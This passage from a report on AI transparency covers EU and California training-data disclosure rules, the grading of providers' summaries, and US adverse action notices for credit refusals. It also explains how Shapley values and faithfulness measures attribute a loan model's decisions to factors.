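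The results also go out of date quickly. The researchers assessed the flagship models of May 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Taking part also requires work from the companies, which have to collect answers from several internal teams and decide what they are willing to release. One company that declined told the researchers that its staff were too busy to write a report.

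## Europe's training-data summaries

Companies can decline to take part in the Stanford index, but EU law requires them to publish some of the same information. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The European Commission intends the summaries to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise their rights. For example, a photographer might want to know whether a company used pictures from her website to train an image generator.

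### What providers must publish

Providers fill in a six-page form from the Commission's AI Office, which published it on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. The first section covers general information, such as the provider's name, the model, and the types and amount of data. In the second, providers describe their sources, which may include public datasets, private datasets, websites they crawled, data from their users, and synthetic data generated by AI models. The third covers how they dealt with limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

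For crawled websites, providers must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content they collected. Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the form leaves it unclear whether to calculate this 10% for each type of content or for all content together. The advocacy group Open Future also objected, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), that providers can give broad ranges for their dataset sizes instead of exact figures.

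The duty to publish training-data summaries has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began generally have until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's guide *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warns that providers might present a new model as an update of an old one to get the later deadline.

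### How researchers in Dublin grade the summaries

The AI Office has not explained how to judge whether a summary is good enough, so the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has devised its own grades. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the assessment into 242 questions, each on a single point, with separate questions for the provider's name and its contact details. An evaluator awards 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for one that is missing or obscure, then multiplies the mark by a weight that reflects the question's importance.

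Each summary receives two grades, from A+ to F. The transparency grade depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade depends on whether readers can easily obtain the information and understand it. Questions that don't apply to a model don't count toward the grades, but optional questions do, so that providers gain by answering them.

The table shows the marks for two early summaries. Phi-4 is a Microsoft model, and Apertus is a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative. A dash means the criterion did not apply.

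| Part of the assessment | Phi-4, transparency | Phi-4, usefulness | Apertus, transparency | Apertus, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document as a whole | 87% | 82% | 87% | 84% |
| General information | 71% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Public datasets | 4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Private datasets | 54% | – | 100% | – |
| Crawled websites | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| User data | 0% | – | 100% | – |
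| Synthetic and other data | 9% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Data processing | 52% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 33% (D) | 25% (F) | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |

Microsoft's document did almost as well as the Swiss one on layout and general information, but lost most of its marks on the data itself. Asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't reveal what data it used. It also left out the section on user data. But Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether the document was meant to satisfy the law, because Microsoft had called it a "data summary" and never mentioned Article 53.

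Some of the Swiss marks of 100% were easy to earn, because the Apertus team stated which sections did not apply to its models, and those sections needed little more than a "no". A company that crawls the web has much more to answer, since 46 of the 242 questions are about crawling. The grades therefore partly reflect how simple a provider's training data is.

Small differences between grades also warrant caution. One researcher marked each summary and a second checked the marks with the first, and they recorded no disagreements. This is weaker evidence of repeatability than the Stanford index provides, because its two scorers worked independently. The totals are also hard to reproduce. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores. Averaging the published section scores for usefulness gives about 70% for SmolLM3, a model from the AI company Hugging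 Face, and 83% for the Polish model Bielik, but the published totals are 86% and 71%. The researchers probably pooled all the weighted marks instead, which is a reasonable method but reverses the order of the two models.

"Correct" also has a limited meaning here. SmolLM3 lost marks for correctness because its makers put information in the wrong field. The researchers describe no check of any provider's answers against its actual training data.

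### From no major providers to 80 summaries

In December 2025, four months after the duty to publish summaries began, Open Future found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only a short passage about their data. OpenAI's passage for GPT-5 was a single sentence, nearly identical to one that had earned the company no points in the Stanford index. By 20 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found four summaries and the Phi-4 file, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

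Most of these companies published their first summaries around the time enforcement began. On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab reported 39 summaries and 20 models without one in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By 2 December, its online table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered more to the large companies than the duty to publish.

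These are counts of documents and models, not of companies. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries, 12 of which still await a grade, and Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing ones. The number missing can rise just because companies release more models, and the lab decides which of these need a summary. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab lists Sol's as missing, but one document might legally cover both models if OpenAI built Sol from Luna.

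By December the lab had graded 64 summaries. The table gives the results for some of the best-graded providers and for the best-known companies.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+ and B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C+ and C | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
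| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing about the work involved but less so about the risks, because a large company facing copyright lawsuits could hand its opponents evidence by naming its sources, while a team that trained only on public datasets has little to fear. The graders also have a position in this debate, since Mozilla, which campaigns for more disclosure, paid for the research, and Gahntz leads its AI policy work.

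IBM came first in the Stanford index with 95 points, but four of its recent Granite models are on the lab's list of models with missing summaries. So is Writer's Palmyra X5, which came second in the index. The results can differ because the Stanford researchers gave points for information wherever a company had published it, while the lab looks for one particular document. IBM may have published much of the same information elsewhere, but a copyright holder looking for the official summary would not find it in the expected form.

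### What the photographer would find

To check whether a company trained a model on pictures from her website, the photographer would first have trouble finding the company's summary. In August the AI Accountability Lab found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. She would then have to work out which models the summary covered. Google published single summaries for whole families of models, even where the models differed significantly.

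A site owner might read that a company had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive has many versions, collected at different times, and most providers did not state which they had used, so she couldn't look up whether the relevant version contained her site. She also couldn't learn whether the company itself had crawled her site, because no provider named the specific websites it had crawled. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers either, and without the name a site owner cannot tell when a crawler is collecting her work, or block it.

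Some answers were too vague to rely on. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which doesn't show when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a particular measure to filter out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did so for the model in question. In the section on illegal content, xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing images of child sexual abuse.

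The lab described these faults in August, and companies may have corrected some of them since, though there is little sign of this in the grades. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received the same C+ and D+ as its summary for the older GPT-5.2. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

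### The companies' replies and the AI Office's first requests

Blankvoort and colleagues report that in January 2026 Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv they were working to understand the requirements, while Mistral did not respond. By late August OpenAI said it was publishing summaries to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Open Future suspects the companies were waiting for someone else to publish first. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest the companies were using the year without enforcement to disclose as little as possible.

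During that year the AI Office mostly offered help and held informal discussions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests about copyright went to developers that had not published the form or had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright. Going by her description, a company that had published a vague summary and answered those questions might not have received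 a copyright request.

A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and then a fine. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, order a company to take specific measures and, as a last resort, fine it up to 3% of its annual turnover. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said the AI Office was still investigating whether providers had complied.

Unlike the Stanford index, the duty is backed by a regulator, but it has no clear threshold for compliance. The Act requires a summary to be "sufficiently detailed", and nobody has established whether a document with a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness meets that test. In their March article, Blankvoort and colleagues judged that all the summaries they had then graded, except the one for Phi-4, clearly met the Act's requirements. The lowest grade among those that met them was a C+. The AI Office is not bound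 by the researchers' judgment.

### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings. These include how the developer acquired and cleaned the data, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

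OpenAI's disclosure in California shows how little detail a developer may give. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. The company does not explicitly tell copyright holders whether it used their work, or state whether the data includes private information. Orr calls early compliance in general "broad and vague".

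xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 to stop the state enforcing the law. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argues that the state is taking its property, in breach of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, and forcing it to speak, in breach of the First.

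On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, since California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But to win on the property claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret, and he found its argument too abstract (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). He said xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

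The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator*. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Open Future doubts that a full summary would reveal any real secrets, because it believes all the major developers train on roughly the same public data. That may be true of the web pages, but companies could still differ in what they license, how they filter their data and how much of each source they use. xAI has published summaries for two Grok models in Europe, so it can evidently describe its data in general terms without revealing what it considers secret. The dispute is therefore about how much detail a law can require.

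### Three assumptions behind disclosure laws

More detailed summaries might still not achieve what lawmakers want. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that laws such as AB 2013 and the AI Act suffer from three fallacies, which it calls the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap. Klyman, a co-author, also helped to write the Stanford index.

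The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and the facts it requires companies to publish. Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of a dataset from access to it. The simplest form of access would let anyone submit a document and learn whether it was in the training data. The photographer needs this kind of access, and neither law provides it. Even a perfect European summary would name her website only if it were among the top 10% of crawled domains, and would not list her pictures. In California she might learn the name of a dataset and when the developer collected it, but Popular AI notes that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

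The enforcement gap arises because a company can meet a disclosure requirement with an inaccurate disclosure. An outsider who has only the finished model can check very little. The model may have memorised a text without reproducing it, and questioning it cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. Omissions are especially hard to detect because the tester must first guess which data the company left out. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints may have to come from consumers, data workers and suppliers who know that a statement is false. The AI Office is better placed than outsiders because it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, as Mätzler reports, and can fine companies that supply incomplete or misleading information in response to its requests, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

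The impact gap is the difference between publishing information and changing what companies do. Shen and colleagues cite research finding that most people neither understand nor use the information companies must give them. This may apply less to training-data summaries, whose most likely readers are lawyers, privacy authorities and researchers. But the Dublin researchers say they have not yet tested their framework with copyright holders or regulators, so even a high grade for usefulness does not show that anyone has used a summary to enforce a right.

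Orr argues that even a complete list of data would not explain why a company chose it. For example, the companies do not disclose how their crawlers select pages, and research on crawlers suggests that selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Open Future is more hopeful about full summaries. It argues that if the summaries turned out to be nearly identical, lawmakers might put less effort into adapting copyright rules and more into sharing the proceeds of AI with the people and institutions that sustain the public information AI depends on.

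## Refused loans in the United States

US lending law requires lenders to explain each refusal of credit to the applicant, whereas the EU and California require developers to publish general facts about their models. Congress introduced this requirement in 1976, long before lenders used machine learning, by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The explanation, called an adverse action notice, gives the lender's main reasons for the refusal. The requirement also covers some changes to existing accounts, such as a refusal to raise a credit limit.

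### What a notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the detailed rules. They consist of Regulation B, which implements the Act, and an official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The reasons it gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If it used a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored. It must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one with no obvious link to repayment, such as the age of the applicant's car. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) treats these rules as a legal requirement of faithfulness.

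The rules on intelligibility are much less strict. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It can choose how many reasons to give, though the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If an American bank had refused Alice, the applicant in the earlier example, it could have given its reasons as just "income" and "payment history".

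The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If an applicant passes the automated scoring and a loan officer then refuses her, the notice must give the loan officer's reasons. A list of the factors that lowered her score would be the wrong explanation of the refusal, even if it described the model accurately.

Regulation B includes sample forms with common reasons for lenders to tick. According to the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, ticking the nearest reason is not enough if the lender used a different factor. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". A lender also cannot rely on the key factors behind an applicant's credit score, which a separate law requires it to disclose when it uses such a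 score, because those factors explain the score rather than the lender's decision.

Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes for the notice in the Act's history. One is to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The other is to help applicants, who can correct errors in their records or learn where they fell short. Both depend on accurate reasons, since a lender could otherwise cite an innocent factor to conceal a refusal based on race. Helping applicants also requires information they can act on, which a bare list of factors may not provide.

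### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

In June 2022 the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed complex algorithms directly. Shanklin and colleagues summarise it as applying the duty to give accurate reasons in full to decisions made with such algorithms. According to a commentary on JD Supra, buying a model from another company did not excuse lenders from this duty. A second circular, 2023-03, covered the proper use of the sample forms.

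The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025). The bureau wrote in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but both circulars were still withdrawn when Shanklin and colleagues wrote in 2026.

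The withdrawal did not change lenders' duties to applicants. The circulars were guidance about existing rules, and the Act, Regulation B's notice requirements and the official interpretation of them remain in force. A lender that uses a neural network therefore has the same duty to give accurate reasons as one that uses a scorecard. Enforcement is less certain, because the bureau announced in the same notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. It pointed out that other federal regulators share its authority over banks, and that state attorneys general can also bring cases.

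A rule of 22 April 2026, effective from 21 July, made larger changes to Regulation B. Previously, a lender could violate the regulation by using a neutral-looking factor that disadvantaged a protected group, unless the factor met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The bureau now holds that the Act does not cover such unintentional effects. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists adverse action notices among the parts that the rule left unchanged. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. KPMG (2026) describes a second final rule, on small-business lending data.

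The April rule leaves the notices unchanged but probably makes them less useful against discrimination. Suppose a bank refuses people because of their postcodes, and most of those refused belong to one ethnic group. Each notice would truthfully give the postcode as the reason, but no applicant could see the pattern from one notice. Under the old rule, a lawyer who established the pattern could challenge it without proving intent. She would now have to show that the bank deliberately chose or used postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. As NCLC explains, the Fair Housing Act still allows claims about unintentional effects in mortgage lending, and some state laws allow them for other loans.

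### From a score to a list of reasons

A model gives each applicant a score, such as the probability that they will default, and the lender refuses anyone whose score is on the wrong side of a cut-off. To explain a refusal, lenders commonly compare the applicant with someone they would have approved. They divide the difference between the two scores among the factors the model uses, and give the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

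The division is simple on Alice's scorecard because each factor has its own points. She scored 3 (6 for income, minus 3 for a missed payment) and needed 6. The table compares her with four people who would have got the loan.

| Comparison case | Score | Difference due to income | Difference due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60,000, no missed payments | 12 | −6 | −3 |
| £45,000, no missed payments | 9 | −3 | −3 |
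| £45,000, one missed payment | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| £30,000, no missed payments | 6 | 0 | −3 |

The main reason Alice was refused a loan could be her income, her missed payment or both equally, depending on the comparison case. This is the reference input against which an attribution measures a decision. The arithmetic in every row is correct, and the model is as readable as a model can be.

The official interpretation gives two acceptable methods for choosing reasons from a scoring system. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. Using an average means the lender doesn't have to choose one person to compare the applicant with. If half of those who only just passed resembled the third row and the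 other half resembled the fourth, Alice would be 1.5 points below average on each factor, and the lender would name both.

These methods assume that each factor has its own score. But machine-learning models often combine factors, so a short credit history might count heavily against people close to their credit limits and hardly at all against others. The lost points then result from both factors together, and the lender needs a rule for dividing them.

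### The Shapley calculation

The usual rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1953 that only one way of sharing a team's winnings among its members meets several reasonable conditions. For a loan, the factors take the place of the team members. The analyst starts with the comparison case and switches its factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. She repeats this for every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that factor is switched, taken over all the orders.

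In symbols, let n be the number of factors and S any set of factors that leaves out factor k. Let v(S) be the model's score for an imaginary person who has the applicant's values for the factors in S and the comparison case's values for the rest. The Shapley value of factor k is then

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every such set S, and |S| is the number of factors in it. The second bracket is the change in score when factor k switches after the factors in S have already switched. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those factors come before k. The Shapley values always add up to the applicant's score minus the comparison case's score.

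A model might use two factors, income and length of credit history, and give a score of 100 if both pass and 0 otherwise. An applicant who fails both scores 0, while the comparison case passes both and scores 100.

| Order of switching | Change from income | Change from credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 100 to 0, or −100 | 0 to 0, or 0 |
| Credit history first | 0 to 0, or 0 | 100 to 0, or −100 |
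| Average | −50 | −50 |

Whichever factor switches first removes all 100 points, and switching the other then changes nothing. Each factor therefore gets −50, and the two values add up to the whole difference.

If the applicant raised only her income and reapplied, she would still fail on credit history and still score 0, even though income has a Shapley value of −50. Shapley values divide the gap between two people's scores, and they do not predict what happens when one of those people changes one thing. A notice naming both factors would be accurate and probably lawful, but it would not tell her that she had to fix both, as a counterfactual would.

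Now suppose the comparison case passes on income but fails on credit history, and so also scores 0. Switching the two factors to the applicant's values, in either order, leaves the score at 0 at each step, so both Shapley values are zero. The model and the applicant are the same as before, but now neither factor appears to have influenced her refusal.

In both calculations, the values add up exactly to the difference in scores, which is −100 in the first and 0 in the second. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact sum shows only that the analyst has accounted for the chosen comparison, not that the comparison was appropriate. A lender can rule out the second calculation by always comparing against approved applicants, but some lenders might instead average over a mixed group. If half of that group passed both factors and half passed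 only on income, each factor would get −25. The order of the reasons would not change here, but it could in a model with more factors.

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, sets out a full procedure for explaining why a loan was refused. The researchers choose an approved case for comparison and calculate Shapley values for the difference between the two cases in the log-odds of default, a scale on which higher numbers mean higher risk. They reject LIME for this purpose because it describes the model only near the refused applicant, and the approved case may be far away. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure.

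They tested the procedure on simulated credit card applications from 50,000 customers, using ten factors. Their model was a neural network constrained on six of the factors so that, for example, more overdue accounts could never lower the predicted risk. Nair and colleagues argue that every credit model should meet such conditions, because a lender could not reasonably tell an applicant that she was refused for having too few overdue accounts. They also object to models whose predictions jump suddenly, including those built from decision trees, because two nearly identical applicants can receive different predictions. Smoother predictions would reduce this problem but not remove it, since any cut-off for approval separates some applicants who are almost the same.

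Several of the ten factors measured nearly the same thing. This is a problem for Shapley values because switching one factor at a time creates imaginary people unlike any in the data, such as someone with several overdue accounts but no overdue debt. The model's predictions for such people are unreliable. Nair and colleagues therefore merged the ten factors into five groups and switched each group as a whole, which also let them run the model far fewer times. The table shows the results for two applicants when the cut-off for refusal was a 25% risk of default.

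| Group of factors | Share of the difference, applicant with 29% risk | Share of the difference, applicant with 86% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Overdue accounts and amounts | 0% | 75.7% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Use of available credit | 0.5% | −0.3% |

The main reasons look clear in both cases. The first applicant had a short credit history and had recently applied for credit several times, and the second had overdue accounts and a fairly short history. A negative share means the group counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

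Shanklin and colleagues examined which of the procedure's choices US law can justify. They showed that choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values is equivalent to choosing, from all possible lists of a fixed length, the list whose factors have the highest average contribution. They therefore treated the procedure as an implicit test of faithfulness, in which the highest average is best, and asked whether a notice should have to pass that test.

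They find good support for comparing the applicant with someone near the cut-off. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, one of the two official methods uses people who only just passed, and applicants learn most from a comparison with the standard they missed. Wells Fargo's procedure allows such a comparison, but the comparison case in the worked example has a predicted risk of 1.6%, far below the 25% cut-off. Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest point at which the applicant would have been approved, but they note that the cut-off line is itself an estimate and that a different comparison for each applicant might be hard to explain to customers.

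The law supports a comparison near the cut-off but does not require it, since the other official method uses the average of all applicants, including those the lender refused. Comparing an applicant with people near the cut-off also does not always settle the reasons for a refusal. The last two rows of Alice's table both describe people exactly at the pass mark, but they lead to opposite reasons.

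How to treat joint effects remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the applicant's credit file overstated how much of her available credit she was using, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

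Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve that problem, but it could leave an applicant with no reasons at all. This would happen in the model that required both income and credit history to pass, because changing either factor alone has no effect. The rules require lenders to give the "principal" reasons, but they do not say which approach to prefer or how to decide whether a factor is principal when it works only in combination with others. Lenders also need not state the size of each factor's contribution, so an applicant cannot see how the lender divided the combined effect among the factors.

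The rules also don't specify how many reasons to list. With four reasons, the notice for the first applicant in Wells Fargo's example would include her use of available credit, which made up 0.5% of the difference. For the second applicant, the fourth reason would have to be something that counted in her favour. Lists of a fixed length are easier to compare, but a lender would do better to stop when the remaining contributions are negligible.

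Grouping facts can also obscure the specific reason for a refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that a large contribution from a group of facts about credit cards does not show whether the trouble was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. An applicant would respond differently to each. Calculating a separate value for each fact does not generally solve this, because the values may not add up to the group's value. In Wells Fargo's example, the separate values for overdue accounts and amounts sum to 76.8% of the second applicant's difference, close to the 75.7% for the group, but those for balances sum to −2.9%, compared with −5.5% for the group.

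### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

Whatever rule a lender chooses, it needs a tool that finds the right factors in a real model. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford's business school tested products from seven companies (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and some open-source tools. They report the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) and say they know of no other public, independent evaluation of its kind. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard centre were among the funders, and both have an interest in whether lenders can use complex models.

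The researchers used real records from one of the three main US credit bureaus, covering about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They built four models to predict who would default within two years. Two were relatively simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and each used 44 features of a person's credit record. The other two were a larger neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, and each used all 652 features. Four of the companies also supplied their own models.

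The complex models predicted defaults better. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who defaulted than to one who did not, where 50% is no better than guessing. The logistic regression reached 82% and the small neural network 80%, compared with 87% for XGBoost and 86% for the larger network. This supports the usual claim that simpler models are less accurate, at least for models built with little manual refinement. The logistic regression was probably more complex than the models lenders traditionally used, so the complex models' advantage over those could be larger.

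The researchers then used each tool to identify the features behind individual refusals. To test the results, they checked whether other applicants with similar values on those features were also likely to be refused. They also changed the features in the applicant's favour and compared the fall in predicted default risk with the fall from changing randomly chosen features or features closely correlated with the ones the tool had identified.

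Some tools passed both checks on both simple and complex models. Others did no better than the correlated features, or even the random ones. A lender using one of these weaker tools would have little basis for telling applicants that its reasons were accurate. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models, so the choice of tool matters more there, where lenders are also less able to check the reasons by reading the model.

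The more reliable tools also tended to agree, especially after the researchers allowed for related features. For example, one tool might identify mortgage payments that were 30 days late as a reason for a refusal, and another might identify payments that were 60 or 90 days late. Both would support the entry "mortgage delinquency" on a notice. This offers some reassurance to lenders that group their factors, as Wells Fargo's researchers do. It also means that an explanation is likely to be incomplete if it names only one of several closely related features.

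The tools were less useful for reducing unfairness. Some could identify features that accounted for much of the difference in predictions between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. But when the researchers dropped a few of those features, as companies recommended, the models became significantly less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches for alternative models, which weighed accuracy and fairness together from the start, did much better.

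Blattner and colleagues could not test the last step in writing a notice, which is translating the tools' findings into the phrases that lenders send to applicants, because the credit bureau required them to hide the names of some features. Even if a tool found the right feature, the lender might still describe it badly.

They also had no independent list of the true reasons for each refusal, so they could show that a tool's chosen features mattered more than random ones, but not that those features were the most important. The result also depends on how a tester changes the features. In the two-factor example, improving only the applicant's income would make a correct explanation look worthless, while improving both factors would raise her score by the full 100 points.

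## Tests of whether an attribution is true to the model

FinRegLab's researchers tested explanation tools by changing some of a model's inputs and checking how its output changed, so they had to choose which inputs to change and what to count as a success. Other researchers have chosen differently, and the same explanation can pass one test and fail another.

### Three measures of faithfulness

Shanklin and colleagues compare three prominent measures. Each requires a score s(x) for the strength of the model's output on input x, such as the probability the model assigns to refusing a loan.

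- **Infidelity** tests the numbers in an attribution φ. The analyst changes the input by a random amount I, uses φ to predict how far s will fall, and squares the error. Infidelity is the average over many such changes, E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²], and lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** tests a list of reasons R. The analyst keeps only the inputs on the list and removes the rest, which gives a new input x_R. Sufficiency is s(x) − s(x_R). Lower is better, because the listed inputs then support the output by themselves.
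- **Comprehensiveness** tests the same list the other way round. The analyst removes the listed inputs and keeps the rest, which gives x_−R. Comprehensiveness is s(x) − s(x_−R). Higher is better, because the output then depended on the listed inputs.

Removing an input from a text means deleting words. In a loan application, the analyst can instead replace the applicant's value with the value from the comparison case.

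The lending model described earlier approves only people who pass on both income and credit history. Suppose it refuses an applicant who fails on both, and the lender names income as the only reason. The comparison case passes on both, and s is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. To measure sufficiency, the analyst keeps the applicant's low income and gives her a good credit history. The model still refuses her, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible score. To measure comprehensiveness, the analyst raises her income to a passing level and leaves her credit history unchanged. The model refuses her again, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, but on this measure 0 is the worst possible score. Naming both factors would get the best possible score on both measures.

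Infidelity depends on which changes the analyst tries. The table gives the infidelity of three attributions for the same refusal.

| Attribution to income and credit history | Repairing one factor at a time | Repairing income, credit history or both, equally often |
|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ (the Shapley values) | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| ⅓ and ⅓ | 1/9 | 1/9 |

If either of two factors is enough to cause a refusal, repairing only one of them changes nothing. An analyst who repairs one factor at a time would therefore give a perfect mark to an attribution in which neither factor matters. If the analyst also tries repairing both, the best attribution assigns a third of the refusal to each factor and leaves the remaining third unattributed.

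These conflicts can also arise in less abrupt models. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four inputs whose score never falls when an input is added. In the table, sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to the two inputs with the highest attributions.

| Attributions to the four inputs | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
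|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure, so a company that chose its measure after seeing the results could call any of these explanations the most faithful.

### An incomplete requirement or unreliable measures

Shanklin and colleagues compare eight such measures by three choices: which changed inputs the analyst compares with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how the analyst combines the results into one number. For infidelity, the analyst makes random changes, a small squared error counts in the explanation's favour, and the results are averaged. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, and a large fall in the score counts in the explanation's favour. Another measure also looks for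 a large fall, but the analyst removes inputs step by step, in rank order.

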